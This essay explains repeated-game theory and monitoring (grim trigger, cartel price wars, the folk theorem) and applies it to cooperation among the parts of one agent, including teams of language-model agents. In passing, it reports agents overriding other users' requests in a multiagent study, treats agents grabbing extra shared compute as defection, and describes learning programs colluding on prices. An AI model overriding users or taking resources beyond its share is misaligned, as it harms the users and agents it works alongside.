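# How imperfect and private monitoring limits cooperation among the parts of one agent

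## What does it mean for the parts of one agent to monitor each other?

In economics and philosophy, an agent is anything that chooses actions to pursue aims. Most theories treat an agent as a single thing with one set of aims, but an older line of thought treats it as a group. Plato divided the soul into reason, spirit and appetite, and Marvin Minsky's *The Society of Mind* (1986) describes a mind as made of many small processes, none of them intelligent alone. On this view, the parts of an agent can have partly different aims, and their interactions produce what looks from outside like a single chooser.

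Repeated interaction may keep the parts of an agent working together, because each part cooperates today knowing that the others will respond tomorrow if it does not. Economists have studied this mechanism for decades as repeated games, in settings such as cartels and trading partnerships. Members of a group cannot respond to cheating they cannot detect, so how well the group cooperates depends on what they can observe of each other's behaviour. Economists call this observation monitoring.

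A *component* here is a part of a larger agent that makes choices of its own. Four kinds of thing might qualify. The most familiar are the successive selves of one person, which philosophers call *time-slices*. For example, a woman may set an alarm for six because she wants to get up early, then switch it off when it rings because she wants to sleep. A brain also contains systems that work in different ways, such as one that repeats habits and one that plans, and they can favour different actions.

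Groups of language-model agents are a newer case. A language model is a program that has learned from a large amount of text to predict what comes next, and it can act as an agent when given a goal and software tools. *Agent team* (Rijo, 2026) describes a group of agents that splits one goal into tasks, claims work from a shared list and exchanges direct messages, usually under a lead agent. Sixteen agents running Anthropic's Claude model built a 100,000-line C compiler, and someone who wanted the compiler could reasonably think of the sixteen as one worker. The fourth and most speculative case is a single neural network, the web of simple numerical units that underlies a language model. Different parts of the network might favour different outputs.

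### Three conditions

The theory fits a case only if each component has its own aims, makes its own choices, and has an incomplete view of the others' choices. The aims must differ enough that some outcomes are better for one component and worse for another. The view must be incomplete because the textbook theory is enough when components see every choice, and components that see none have nothing to respond to. Components don't need an inner life to meet these conditions. A component has an aim, in the sense needed here, if its behaviour systematically favours some outcomes over others, and it sees a choice if its behaviour can vary with that choice.

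Groups of agents built from the same language models can meet the conditions in one arrangement and fail them in another. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents work together efficiently when they can treat each other as tools with well-defined inputs and outputs, but stumble when they have to treat each other as long-lived peers with their own goals. Agents acting as peers have aims and choices that matter to the game, which agents used as tools hardly have.

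Agents most clearly have separate aims when they serve different people. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) built four simulated environments in which users' agents had to share something, such as a compute budget or the money for a group food order, and tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba. In all four, the group did worse when each user had their own agent than when one agent served everyone. Some of the failures look like conflict, such as agents overriding other users' requests. But others, such as teams stalling as they grew, could also happen among agents that want exactly the same thing, so the result does not by itself show that differing aims caused the worse performance.

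The components must also interact repeatedly. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) illustrates this with commercial chatbots, which serve billions of users but form no lasting relationships and don't influence one another over time. They are not playing a repeated game, however many of them there are.

A person's successive selves fit the model poorly for another reason. *Repeated Games with Public Monitoring* (Wolitzky, 2024) describes the standard version, in which a fixed set of players plays a fixed game repeatedly, but each successive self acts only once. Tomorrow's self can hurt today's only by abandoning plans that today's self cares about. The parts of a neural network raise a more basic doubt, because it is an open question whether they have aims and choices at all.

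### The prisoner's dilemma with everything in view

The prisoner's dilemma is the simplest situation in which each part gains by cheating the other. For example, two agents might share one compute budget. An agent cooperates by taking only what the task needs and defects by taking more. In each cell below, the first number is the payoff to the player who chooses the row.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
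|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **Defect** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

If they play once, each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Defecting earns 2 instead of 1 against a cooperator, and 0 instead of −1 against a defector. So both defect and get 0, though each would have got 1 if they had both cooperated.

Suppose the same two players play this game, the *stage game*, round after round without end. The *discount factor* δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight of the next round's payoff relative to this round's. A patient player has a δ close to 1. A higher chance that the relationship ends before the next round can also be represented by a lower δ. Suppose also that each player sees exactly what the other did, and that both follow *grim trigger*, a rule under which they cooperate until somebody defects and then defect forever.

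Ozdaglar (2010), in *Repeated Games*, works through this case with the same payoffs. Multiplying every total by (1 − δ) turns it into an average per round, so that a steady stream of 1s is worth 1. The two options are then:

- cooperate throughout: (1 − δ)(1 + δ + δ² + …) = 1
- defect now: (1 − δ)(2 + 0 + 0 + …) = 2(1 − δ)

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting exactly when 1 ≥ 2(1 − δ), that is, when δ ≥ 1/2. A player with δ = 0.6 compares 1 with 0.8 and cooperates. A player with δ = 0.4 compares 1 with 1.2 and defects, taking the immediate payoff of 2. No other threat could sustain cooperation when δ is below 1/2, because permanent retaliation already holds a defector's later payoffs to 0, and a player can always secure at least 0 by defecting every round.

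The threshold of one half depends on these payoffs. In *Topics in Repeated Games*, Wolitzky (2024) uses a more general version of the game in which a lone defector gets 1 + g. The same arithmetic then gives a threshold of g/(1 + g), and here g is 1. If a lone defector got 4 instead of 2, g would be 3 and the players would need a δ of at least 3/4.

### Why no court is needed

A threat does little to deter defection if the player who made it would rather not carry it out. The threat of permanent retaliation is credible because, once somebody has defected, each player expects the other to defect from then on, and cooperating against a defector earns −1 while defecting earns 0. Carrying out the threat is therefore each player's best move. Before any defection, cooperation is the best move for a patient enough player. The players therefore never need an outsider to impose a fine.

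*Weakly Belief-Free Equilibria in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (Kandori, 2008) describes an equilibrium of a repeated game as a "self-enforcing agreement". Ohio State University's lecture notes, *Repeated Games*, similarly describe repetition as a substitute for the ability to make binding agreements. This makes the theory attractive for studying the parts of one agent, because binding agreements between them are hard to make. For example, Monday's self can resolve to go running on Tuesday, but no court will enforce that resolution if Tuesday's self stays in bed.

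Wolitzky lists the conditions for sustaining cooperation through repeated interaction as patience, credible rewards and punishments, and enough information to base those rewards and punishments on what players actually did. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation also fails if the players know which round is last. Both defect in that round because no later punishment is possible. Since their choices in the round before cannot change this, they defect there too, and Ozdaglar shows that the same reasoning extends back to the first round. In theory, two agents that know their job has exactly fifty steps will cooperate no more than two agents that meet once.

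A self-enforcing arrangement is not necessarily a good one. Mutual defection in every round is an equilibrium of the repeated dilemma however patient the players are. Ozdaglar also gives a different stage game in which sensible one-off play earns each player 2. When that game is repeated, players with δ of at least 1/2 can hold each other indefinitely to actions that earn each of them 1, because any deviation triggers an even worse round. An agent could therefore be stable even though all its parts would do better under another arrangement.

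### Agents as coalitions and hierarchies

Several AI safety researchers want a theory in which agents contain agents, and such a theory quickly raises the problem of enforcement. Richard Ngo's *Coalitional agency* treats an agent's goals as subagents that pursue their own interests and bargain over how the whole agent develops. These bargains work only if the subagents can keep them. If two subagents toss a coin for control, the loser has a strong incentive to break the deal, and Ngo asks what would make such agreements binding without external enforcement. The problem is hardest over time, because a later version of an agent may know far more than the earlier version that made a mistaken and damaging commitment.

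Ngo's tentative answer is an argument from symmetry. If I break my past self's commitments, what stops my future self from breaking mine? An agent that reasons this way has a motive to make a habit of keeping to its earlier decisions. The argument closely resembles the calculation above, since it weighs a breach today against the loss of later cooperation. If it works in the same way, later selves must be able to tell whether earlier ones kept their commitments. Ngo calls the whole picture speculative and concedes that the lower a subagent's level, the less plausible it is that it has the awareness of its situation that the bargaining requires. MATS, a programme that pairs junior researchers with mentors, lists among recent projects under Ngo a study of past, present and future selves as a mixed-motive game, in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict.

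In *Hierarchical Agency*, Jan Kulveit describes a company made up of departments, or a state made up of citizens, as a "superagent" composed of subagents, where it is useful to think of both layers as having beliefs and goals. An AI system might likewise contain "smaller AIs", such as one that tracks helpfulness to the user and another that tracks harmlessness. Kulveit says that no good mathematics exists for this. A suitable formalism would describe every level with the same kind of object, and could express a conflict between levels or a superagent that gains power at its subagents' expense. Kulveit observes that people differ in how they run themselves. Some keep an "internal dictatorship" that suppresses many of their motives, while Kulveit aims for a cooperative arrangement in which the different desires "trust the whole". Suppression requires a component strong enough to impose it,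 so cooperation among roughly equal parts needs some other way to deal with cheats, and repeated games are the best-developed candidate.

*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025) models part of this mathematically. Each subagent is a probability distribution over outputs. An output's value to a subagent is the logarithm of the probability that subagent gives it, so more probable outputs are worth more. The network's distribution is a weighted geometric mean of the subagents' distributions, rescaled to sum to one. A subagent gains from membership if outputs drawn from the network's distribution are worth more to it, on average, than outputs drawn from its own.

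With only two possible outputs, two subagents that disagree can provably never both gain from pooling. With three or more, they sometimes can. For example, two subagents might each give 90% to the same output and split the rest 7% and 3% between two others, in opposite order. Pooling them equally gives the shared favourite 90.8% and slightly raises the average value to each, from −0.386 to −0.381. But the analysis covers only a single step. It identifies coalitions that are worth joining and leaves open what would stop a member from cheating after joining.

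### What a component can see

In a repeated game with imperfect information, the players' choices in a round produce signals, and each player sees its own choice and signal. The monitoring structure is the rule p(*y* | *a*), which gives the probability of each list of signals *y* after each list of choices *a*, where each list has one entry per player. Wolitzky gives the standard classification of these structures, which depends on how much the players' signals can differ from the truth and from one another.

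Under *perfect monitoring*, every player's signal is the list of what everyone did. An agent team's shared task list comes close if it shows which agent claimed each task. No agent can then take the easy jobs without the others being able to see it. But the list gives perfect monitoring only of who took which task, and doesn't show how well the work was done.

Under *imperfect public monitoring*, all players see the same noisy signal but not the actions themselves. In the standard economic example, a group of firms each choose how much to produce and then observe one market price, which depends on everyone's output and on random swings in demand. A bathroom scale can provide the same kind of signal to the parts of one person. If a dieter writes down the reading every Sunday, all the later time-slices who check the notebook see the same number. That number depends on what the earlier ones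 ate, but also on salt, water and the time of day, so it can be high even after a week of perfect restraint.

Under *private monitoring*, each player sees a signal that the others do not. The economists' example is firms that may secretly cut prices for customers: each firm sees only its own sales and has to guess from them what its rivals charged. Direct messages put a team of agents in the same position. One agent may learn from a colleague's message that a job is going badly, while a third agent, which received a different message or none, has no reason for concern. The first cannot tell what the third knows. If the signal were public, the agents would know that they all had the same evidence, however poor, and could change course together. Under private monitoring, as Kandori explains, each has to infer what the others will do next, even though that depends on a history it never saw.

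## Why does noise force punishment even when no part has cheated?

Grim trigger, which punishes a defection permanently, depends on players seeing exactly what the others did. Under imperfect public monitoring, they see only a shared noisy signal. Suppose two agents share a compute budget and can see only whether it ran out early, which happens on one day in ten even when both take no more than they need. If they treat every shortage as a defection, they will stop cooperating after ten days on average, though neither has cheated.

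If the agents overlook every shortage that is probably innocent, an agent that takes too much loses nothing by it, and both will take too much. To deter cheating, they must sometimes respond to a shortage by cooperating less. Since they can't tell cheating from bad luck, they will sometimes do this when neither has cheated.

### Price wars in an honest cartel

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, analysed this problem for a cartel, a group of firms that agree to limit production to keep the price high. The firms see only the market price, so a low price may mean either that one of them produced more than its share or that customers wanted less.

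The firms agree on a trigger price. As long as the market price stays at or above it, each firm produces its restricted share. When the price falls below the trigger, they all switch to the amounts they would produce without a cartel. They do this for a fixed number of periods, whatever the price does in the meantime, and then return to restricted output. The stretch of low profits is a *punishment phase*, which an outsider would call a price war.

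A firm that produces a little more than agreed sells more today, but it also pushes the price down and so makes a price war more likely, which would cut every firm's profits, including its own. In equilibrium these effects exactly balance at the agreed output, so no firm gains by producing more.

It follows that nobody ever cheats. Each firm can work out that the others have no reason to, so when the price falls, they all know that demand was weak. They still start the price war, for two reasons. A firm does best to compete while the others are competing, so none gains by holding back alone. And if the firms excused low prices whenever they believed that everyone had been honest, any firm could produce extra without risking a price war, so they would start to cheat.

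In this model, price wars help hold the cartel together, whereas economists had usually seen them as a sign that a cartel was breaking down. Green and Porter also note that in the most profitable version of the scheme, the firms accept less than the full monopoly profit even in normal times so that price wars can be rarer or shorter.

In Green and Porter's numerical example, the price has a 2.5% chance of falling below the trigger in any normal week, and a price war lasts ten weeks. The firms therefore cooperate for forty weeks on average between price wars, and spend a fifth of their time in price wars even when no firm cheats.

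Those numbers are close to estimates for a real cartel, the Joint Executive Committee, which American railroads ran in the 1880s. *A Study of Cartel Stability* (Porter, 1983) used weekly data from 1880 to 1886 to test whether the cartel's prices reflected switches between collusion and competition, and Green and Porter regard the results as presumptive evidence for their theory. *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee* (Ellison, 1994) re-examined the case and found some support for the theory. *Corn Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee (1880-1886)* (Mariuzzo and Walsh, 2009) found that unexpected shocks in commodity markets set off the unstable periods, while ordinary demand cycles did not. That fits the theory well, because firms can allow for a cycle they expect. It is harder to establish that the railroads never cheated, and Ellison also examined whether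 they secretly cut prices.

Players can come to behave this way without understanding the reasoning behind it. In *Algorithmic Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) put two simple learning programs into a version of the same market. The programs used Q-learning, a method that estimates by trial and error how much each action will earn in the long run. They were not instructed to collude and could not communicate, and each could respond only to the previous period's price. Across 1,000 sessions, they came to earn an average of about 76% of the extra profit that perfect collusion would have brought.

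The programs sustained this with temporary price wars, which either cheating or weak demand set off. They stored only one period in memory, so they could not track how long a war had lasted. The lower the last price, the more they produced, so each war faded as the price recovered. Calvano and colleagues estimate that imperfect monitoring by itself cost the programs about nine percentage points of the extra profit, and about twice as much when demand varied more widely.

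### What the noise costs

The loss can be calculated exactly in the prisoner's dilemma. As before, each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 2. After each round both players see the same signal, which is either good or bad. A bad signal has probability *p* if both cooperated and a higher probability *q* if one of them defected. The *likelihood ratio* *L* = *q*/*p* is how many times more probable a bad signal is after one player defects than after mutual cooperation.

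Suppose that a bad signal starts permanent defection with probability *r*. The players can settle this with a random draw that they both see, such as a coin toss. Let *v* be the average payoff per round to each player when both follow the arrangement. Permanent defection pays 0, so a player compares:

- cooperate: *v* = (1 − δ) + δ(1 − *pr*)*v*
- defect this round: 2(1 − δ) + δ(1 − *qr*)*v*

Cooperating is at least as good when δ(*q* − *p*)*rv* ≥ 1 − δ. The right-hand side is the immediate gain from defecting, and the left-hand side is the extra punishment that the player can expect. Punishment hurts both players, so they should choose the smallest *r* that deters defection, which makes the two sides equal. Putting that value into the first line gives

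*v* = 1 − *p*/(*q* − *p*) = 1 − 1/(*L* − 1).

Leaving discounting aside, defecting gains a player 1 today and raises the chance of a bad signal by *q* − *p*. To cancel that gain, each bad signal must reduce the player's payoff by 1/(*q* − *p*) on average, measured in today's payoffs. But honest players also see a bad signal with probability *p* in every round, so they lose an average of *p*/(*q* − *p*) per round.

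| *p* | *q* | *L* | Cost of a bad signal | Average loss per round | Payoff *v* | Lowest δ that works |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 50 | 2.04 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 0 | none |

The last column follows because *r* is a probability and cannot exceed 1, which requires δ ≥ 1/(1 + *q* − 2*p*). When *p* is 0.2 and *q* is 0.4, the punishments cancel the entire gain from cooperation, so the players do no better than if they had defected from the start. In this game, cooperation is worth attempting only if a bad signal is more than twice as likely after a defection as after cooperation.

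A different kind of punishment would not reduce the loss. A shorter but more certain punishment would have to impose as large an expected loss to deter defection. The players also cannot make up the loss by rewarding each other after good signals, because the most they can do then is continue the best arrangement they have. Therefore, *v* is the highest payoff they can reach in any equilibrium that always treats both players alike.

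The general formula comes from *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom, 1991). *Optimal Sharing Rules in Repeated Partnerships* (Kobayashi, Ohta and Sekiguchi, 2008) describes it as the payoff from full cooperation minus a loss equal to the gain from a deviation divided by *L* − 1. (A deviation is any action other than the prescribed one.) The 2008 paper also extends the formula to unequal partners, each with a separate gain and likelihood ratio.

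### Why patience does not help

The discount factor δ does not appear in the formula for *v*, so once the players are patient enough for the arrangement to work, more patience does not change the loss. Under perfect monitoring, by contrast, players with a δ of at least 1/2 get the full payoff of 1.

Greater patience does not raise the players' average payoff, because its two effects cancel. Patient players can punish fewer bad signals, so their cooperation lasts longer, but they also care more about the rounds after it ends. When *p* = 0.1 and *q* = 0.5, players with a δ of 0.9 need to respond to 37% of bad signals with permanent defection, and their cooperation lasts about 27 rounds on average. Players with a δ of 0.99 need to do so for only 3.4% of bad signals, and they cooperate for about 300 rounds on average. Both pairs get an average payoff of 0.75.

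Patience can help indirectly if some bad signals are stronger evidence of defection than others. Suppose the two agents with the shared budget can distinguish a severe shortage from a mild one. When both cooperate, the probability of a severe shortage is 1% and that of a mild one is 19%. When one of them takes too much, the probabilities rise to 10% and 30%. If the agents punish every shortage, *p* is 0.2 and *q* is 0.4, and cooperation is worth nothing. If they punish only severe shortages, *L* is 10 and each gets 0.89. But severe shortages are rare even after a defection, so the punishment has to be harsh, and it deters only agents with a δ of about 0.93 or more.

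The best cartel schemes follow the same principle. *green porter model and aps1986* (2010), a blog post, reproduces the economist David Pearce's account of work with Abreu and Stacchetti that improved on Green and Porter's rule. The best symmetric scheme punishes a narrow range of low prices as severely as possible. Punishing a wider range mildly is generally inefficient, because a wider range separates good behaviour from bad less well. After each period of the best equilibrium, the firms either restart it or begin the worst one, so only two levels of output occur.

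### Two partners and one result

In the prisoner's dilemma players can only cooperate or defect, so one might suspect that the loss would disappear if they could adjust their behaviour more finely. Radner, Myerson and Maskin (1986), in *An Example of a Repeated Partnership Game with Discounting*, showed that it need not. In their example, two partners each choose how much effort to put into a project, and neither can see the other's effort. The probability of success is the sum of the two efforts, up to a maximum of 1. Success is worth 1 to each partner and failure is worth nothing. Effort costs a partner *q* times the square of the effort, where *q* is now a cost and has nothing to do with the probability above. With *q* at 2.8, the figures are:

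| | Effort of each partner | Chance of success | Payoff to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot equilibrium | 0.179 | 36% | 0.268 |
| Best repeated equilibrium | 0.5 | 100% | 0.300 |
| Symmetric optimum | 0.357 | 71% | 0.357 |

Partners who meet once do too little, because each bears the whole cost of their own effort while half the benefit goes to the other. Repetition helps only a little. At any positive discount rate, the partners' average payoff cannot exceed 0.300, about a third of the way from the one-shot payoff to the optimum.

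In the best repeated equilibrium, each partner puts in 0.5, which is more than the optimal level of effort. At the optimal level, the project fails 29% of the time even when both do their share, so a failure is weak evidence that anyone slacked. At 0.5, the project fails only if somebody has slacked. The partners can therefore threaten to return to one-shot behaviour forever after a failure, and they never have to carry out the threat. They avoid false alarms, but the burden of the extra effort exceeds its benefit.

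The alternative is to aim for optimal effort and punish failures just enough to deter slacking. In this example, the punishment for a failure would have to lower each partner's payoff by 1, and failures would happen 29% of the time. The average payoff would fall from 0.357 to about 0.07, which is less than the partners would get by not cooperating at all.

The limit disappears if the partners do not discount the future and care only about their long-run average payoff. Radner and colleagues show that the partners can then reach any efficient outcome that is better for both than the one-shot equilibrium. The best achievable payoff therefore jumps when the discount rate reaches zero, instead of rising smoothly towards the optimum as the partners become more patient. The result without discounting is a poor guide to an agent whose components discount the future even slightly.

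Cooperation falls short of efficiency because both partners' efforts are hidden. If only one is hidden, as when an employer's payments are visible but a worker's effort is not, patient players can get very close to an efficient outcome. Radner and colleagues explain the difference informally. A player whose effort is hidden needs to do worse than average after a bad result and better than average after a good one. When only the worker's effort is hidden, the employer can pay for the worker's reward after a good result and recover the money after a bad one, so nothing is wasted.

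When both partners need a reward to cooperate, both must do better than average after the same good result. That is possible only if their average payoff is below what is feasible. The size of the reward each partner needs does not depend on the discount factor, so greater patience does not eliminate this shortfall.

In Kobayashi and colleagues' version of the partnership, each partner either works or shirks, and a bad result does not reveal which of them shirked. The partners therefore have to punish each other whenever the result is bad. If a signal pointed to one partner, the other could gain from the punishment, and much of the waste could be avoided.

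Kobayashi and colleagues find that patient partners cannot sustain a higher total even by letting their division of the proceeds depend on past results. Sometimes the partners do better to give up on joint effort. With the parameters from one of their examples, the two partners together would earn 1.23 per round if both could be relied on to work. The most they can sustain is 1.11, and only if δ is at least 0.55. Less patient partners do best to let the more productive one do all the work and keep all the proceeds, for a total of 0.64. An agent made of impatient components might likewise do better to leave a task to one of them than to have them police each other.

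### A punishment phase inside one agent

Green and Porter's firms are only an analogy for the parts of one agent. The dieter who steps on the scale every Sunday might have a rule that a reading above 80 kilograms ends the diet for two weeks. The rule gives the dieter a reason to refuse cake each day, since eating it makes a high reading more likely. Sooner or later, the scale will read high even though the dieter has kept to the diet, and the two lost weeks that follow would be a punishment phase. If the dieter always excused such readings, the same excuse would be available after a week of cake.

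If a team of agents shares a compute budget, a punishment phase might be a run of jobs in which every agent takes as much compute as it can. An observer who saw only those jobs might conclude that the team's cooperation had broken down for good, just as economists used to conclude that a price war meant the end of a cartel.

*Poverty and Self-Control* (Bernheim, Ray and Yeltekin, 2013) models something close to this inside a single person. The players are the successive selves of someone who gives extra weight to the present and so has trouble saving. A personal rule, such as a commitment to save a certain amount, holds because breaking it would change what later selves do. The most effective punishment for a breach is to spend heavily for one period and then return to the best path, which is not hard for a self that is already tempted to spend.

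The punishment also has to be severe enough to deter. Bernheim and colleagues show that people with intermediate degrees of present bias may be able to save if they start with substantial assets, but not if they start with very little. Roughly, someone with little money and limited credit has little to lose from a spending spree, so the prospect of one is a weak deterrent.

In *Addiction and Bright-line Rules* (Dong, 2025), the punishment is permanent. A person keeps consumption of an addictive good low as long as past use stays below a line, and a small lapse across the line leads to lasting heavy use. Dong argues that this fits addiction better than a short binge does. An unexpected shock can also tempt a moderate user across the line, so bad luck alone can cause a relapse.

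In both models, punishment follows a real lapse, because later selves can see what earlier selves did, or at least its accumulated effect. The cartel model suggests that if later selves saw only a noisy signal, some binges and relapses would occur without any earlier lapse. This prediction is by analogy and assumes that people's later selves are as uncertain about the past as firms are about their rivals.

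The components also might not carry out the punishment. *Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria*, a forum post about conflict between time-slices, describes an agent whose time-slices all keep to an inferior routine because each expects endless punishment if it departs from it. The post raises the question of whether later time-slices would carry out this threat if one departed anyway. The firms in the cartel would carry out theirs, since each does best to compete while the others are competing.

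But the firms would all be better off if they could agree to call off a price war that they know nobody deserved, and the parts of one agent may reach such an agreement more easily than rival firms do. The dieter can decide on Monday morning that Sunday's reading was just due to salt and resume the diet. If the dieter can always do this, the threat of two lost weeks won't deter cheating.

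## When can the parts tell which of them defected?

If a low price showed which firm had produced too much, Green and Porter's cartel could avoid much of the waste of its price wars. Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin generalized this idea in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (1994). They proved that patient enough players can get as close as they like to full cooperation, even when public signals are noisy, if the signals distinguish one player's deviations from another's.

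Their result is a *folk theorem*, meaning that sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any feasible payoffs that give each player more than the lowest payoff the others can force on it. In the prisoner's dilemma, that lowest payoff is 0.

### Splitting a payoff into today and later

A strategy in a repeated game has to specify an action after every possible history of signals, so comparing strategies one by one is hopeless. Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1990), in *Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, developed a method that works with payoffs instead. Any equilibrium payoff has two parts: what the player gets today, and its *continuation value*, the average payoff it expects from the next round onward. If the players choose actions *a*, player *i*'s payoff is

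*v*ᵢ = (1 − δ)*u*ᵢ(*a*) + δ Σ p(*y* | *a*)*w*ᵢ(*y*)

where *u*ᵢ(*a*) is today's payoff, *w*ᵢ(*y*) is the continuation value after signal *y*, and the sum runs over all the signals. In equilibrium, no player can raise its own total by acting differently today. The continuation values after each signal must also be equilibrium payoffs themselves, since otherwise the players would not carry out what they had promised or threatened.

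The second requirement leads to a simple test, even though it looks circular. A set of payoff pairs is *self-generating* if the players can produce every pair in it by choosing suitable actions today and then continuing with pairs from the same set. Every pair in a self-generating set is an equilibrium payoff.

Levin (2006), in *Repeated Games II*, applies the test to the prisoner's dilemma with perfect monitoring, using a set of two payoff pairs, (1, 1) and (0, 0). To produce (1, 1), both players cooperate today, then continue with (1, 1) if both cooperated and with (0, 0) if either defected. Neither gains by defecting if δ is at least 1/2. To produce (0, 0), both defect and continue with (0, 0) whatever happens. The set therefore passes the test, with the same threshold as grim trigger.

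The set must be bounded. Otherwise, as Wolitzky explains, players could justify any payoff *v* today by promising *v*/δ tomorrow, *v*/δ² the day after and so on, like a debtor who repays every loan with a larger one.

The method also requires players to base their choices on the public signals alone. If they also used their memories of their own past actions, they would start the next round with different information and might disagree about what should follow. But *Efficiency in Repeated Games Revisited* (Kandori and Obara, 2006) showed that players can sometimes cooperate more efficiently if they do use their own past actions.

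### What the signals must reveal

The theorem requires signals that show whether a player deviated and which player it was. The second property, *identifiability*, means that deviations by different players change the signal probabilities in different ways. Economists express both requirements through the rank of a matrix, which is the largest number of its rows that are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others.

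Hold everyone except player *i* to the prescribed actions, and write the signal probabilities after each of player *i*'s possible actions as a row. These rows form a matrix P*ᵢ*. Stacking it on top of the matrix for player *j* gives a larger one, P*ᵢⱼ*. If *i* has *m* possible actions and *j* has *n*, the conditions are:

- *Individual full rank*: P*ᵢ* has rank *m*. Each of the player's actions has a different effect on the signals, and no mixture of its other actions can imitate it.
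- *Pairwise full rank*: P*ᵢⱼ* has rank *m* + *n* − 1. This is the highest rank possible, because the row for the prescribed actions appears in both halves. No deviation by one player can then pass for a deviation by the other.
- *Pairwise identifiability*: the rank of P*ᵢⱼ* is the rank of P*ᵢ* plus the rank of P*ⱼ*, minus 1. This is weaker, because it allows some of a player's actions to look the same as each other. But if the signals can reveal a deviation, they must also show which of the two players made it.

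Suppose two agents write reports together, one researching and the other editing. The client accepts a report, returns it because the facts are wrong, or returns it because the writing is poor.

| | Accepted | Returned for facts | Returned for writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both do their share | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Researcher slacks | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Editor slacks | 50% | 10% | 40% |

Each agent has two actions, so pairwise full rank requires a rank of 2 + 2 − 1 = 3. The three rows are linearly independent, so the condition holds. A report with wrong facts is four times as likely if the researcher slacked, and no more likely if the editor did. It does not prove that the researcher slacked, because a tenth of reports have wrong facts even when the researcher doesn't slack.

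If the client only accepts or rejects, the last two rows are identical, and nobody can tell who is to blame. Unequal effects would not help. If the editor's slacking lowered the acceptance rate only to 65%, a researcher who slacked half the time would lower it to 65% too. Two signals allow at most two linearly independent rows, so the condition needs at least three signals. The partnership that Radner and colleagues studied has only two, because its project either succeeds or fails.

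More signals do not help if slacking by either agent affects them in the same way. In that case, the last two rows would still be identical even if the client graded each report from one to ten.

Acting at random can sometimes make the two agents' deviations distinguishable. According to a blog post, *Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (Econometrica 1994)* (2005), one version of the theorem requires pairwise full rank at only a single pattern of behaviour, which may include random actions. Suppose that reports are disastrous mainly when both agents slack. If the researcher skips its share at random in one round out of twenty, slacking by the editor will sometimes coincide with this and cause a disaster, while slacking by the researcher alone will not. The two deviations therefore have slightly different effects. This fails if the effects of slacking simply add up, because slacking by both agents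 then produces no distinct pattern.

The trick is also fragile, since the researcher will act at random only if it is exactly indifferent between working and slacking, which depends on δ. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (2025) looks for arrangements that work without precise knowledge of δ. It extends the folk theorem to noisy public signals in the special case where each player's actions affect a separate signal.

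Players do not always need linear independence, as Fudenberg and Yamamoto (2010) note in *Repeated Games Where the Payoffs and Monitoring Structure Are Unknown*. Suppose one player can cheat only by overspending a shared budget and the other only by hoarding it. A signal that shows only whether the balance is high or low is enough to identify who cheated, because the two kinds of cheating move the balance in opposite directions.

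Larger groups have to meet the condition only for each pair of players. If value can move between the first and second players, and between the second and third, the group can combine these transfers to deter all three from defecting. Three signals could therefore be enough in principle for sixteen agents with two actions each, provided that each agent's slacking shifted the signal probabilities differently from every other agent's. Bernard and Frei (2016), in *The folk theorem with imperfect public information in continuous time*, proved a similar theorem for any number of players who can act at every moment and see a continuously noisy signal.

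### Moving value instead of destroying it

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each component a payoff of 1. Suppose each component has its own public signal, which is correct with probability 0.9, so it is bad 10% of the time after that component cooperates and 90% of the time after it defects. Whenever a component's signal is bad, its continuation value falls by *x* and the other's rises by *x*. If both signals are bad, the transfers cancel.

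Defecting gains a component 1 today, which has a weight of 1 − δ. It also raises the chance of losing *x* by 0.8, and that loss has a weight of δ. The transfer therefore deters defection if 0.8δ*x* is at least 1 − δ, so the smallest one that works is

*x* = (1 − δ)/(0.8δ).

The required change in a component's average payoff is about 0.066 when δ is 0.95 and 0.013 when δ is 0.99. The fine is 1.25 in today's payoffs in both cases, but a more patient component can spread it over a longer future, so its average payoff has to change less.

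Components that cooperate will still appear to have defected in one round out of ten. But each receives a transfer for the other's bad signals as often as it makes one for its own, so the transfers cancel out on average.

With the same signals, the components do much worse if every punishment falls on both of them. The strongest evidence for a joint punishment is two bad signals at once, which occur with probability 1% if both cooperate and 9% if one defects. The likelihood ratio is 9, so by the formula for symmetric punishment each component loses 1/8 per round and gets at most 0.875, however patient it is. The blog post quotes Fudenberg and colleagues, who make the same point about the cartel. They say that equilibria like Green and Porter's are inefficient only because they treat all the firms alike, and that even slightly unequal treatment restores the folk theorem.

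Targeting matters in large groups too. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026) found in *Repeated Games with Many Players* that cooperation requires much stricter conditions if incentives have to raise or lower everyone's payoffs together.

If the components have money, the transfer is simple. In a similar game, Wolitzky has each player pay the other a fixed sum after a bad signal, and refusing to pay triggers permanent defection. With this arrangement, patient players get the full cooperative payoff, because any money one player loses goes to the other.

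Components without money can transfer payoff by taking turns instead. Suppose two agents share a compute budget, and in a few rounds one of them is allowed to run an oversized job while the other keeps to its ration. The favoured agent gets 2 and the other gets −1, so each such turn lowers the total from 2 to 1. But giving the turn to one agent instead of the other moves 3 units of payoff between them without changing the total. After a bad signal, the suspect can therefore lose some of its turns to its partner.

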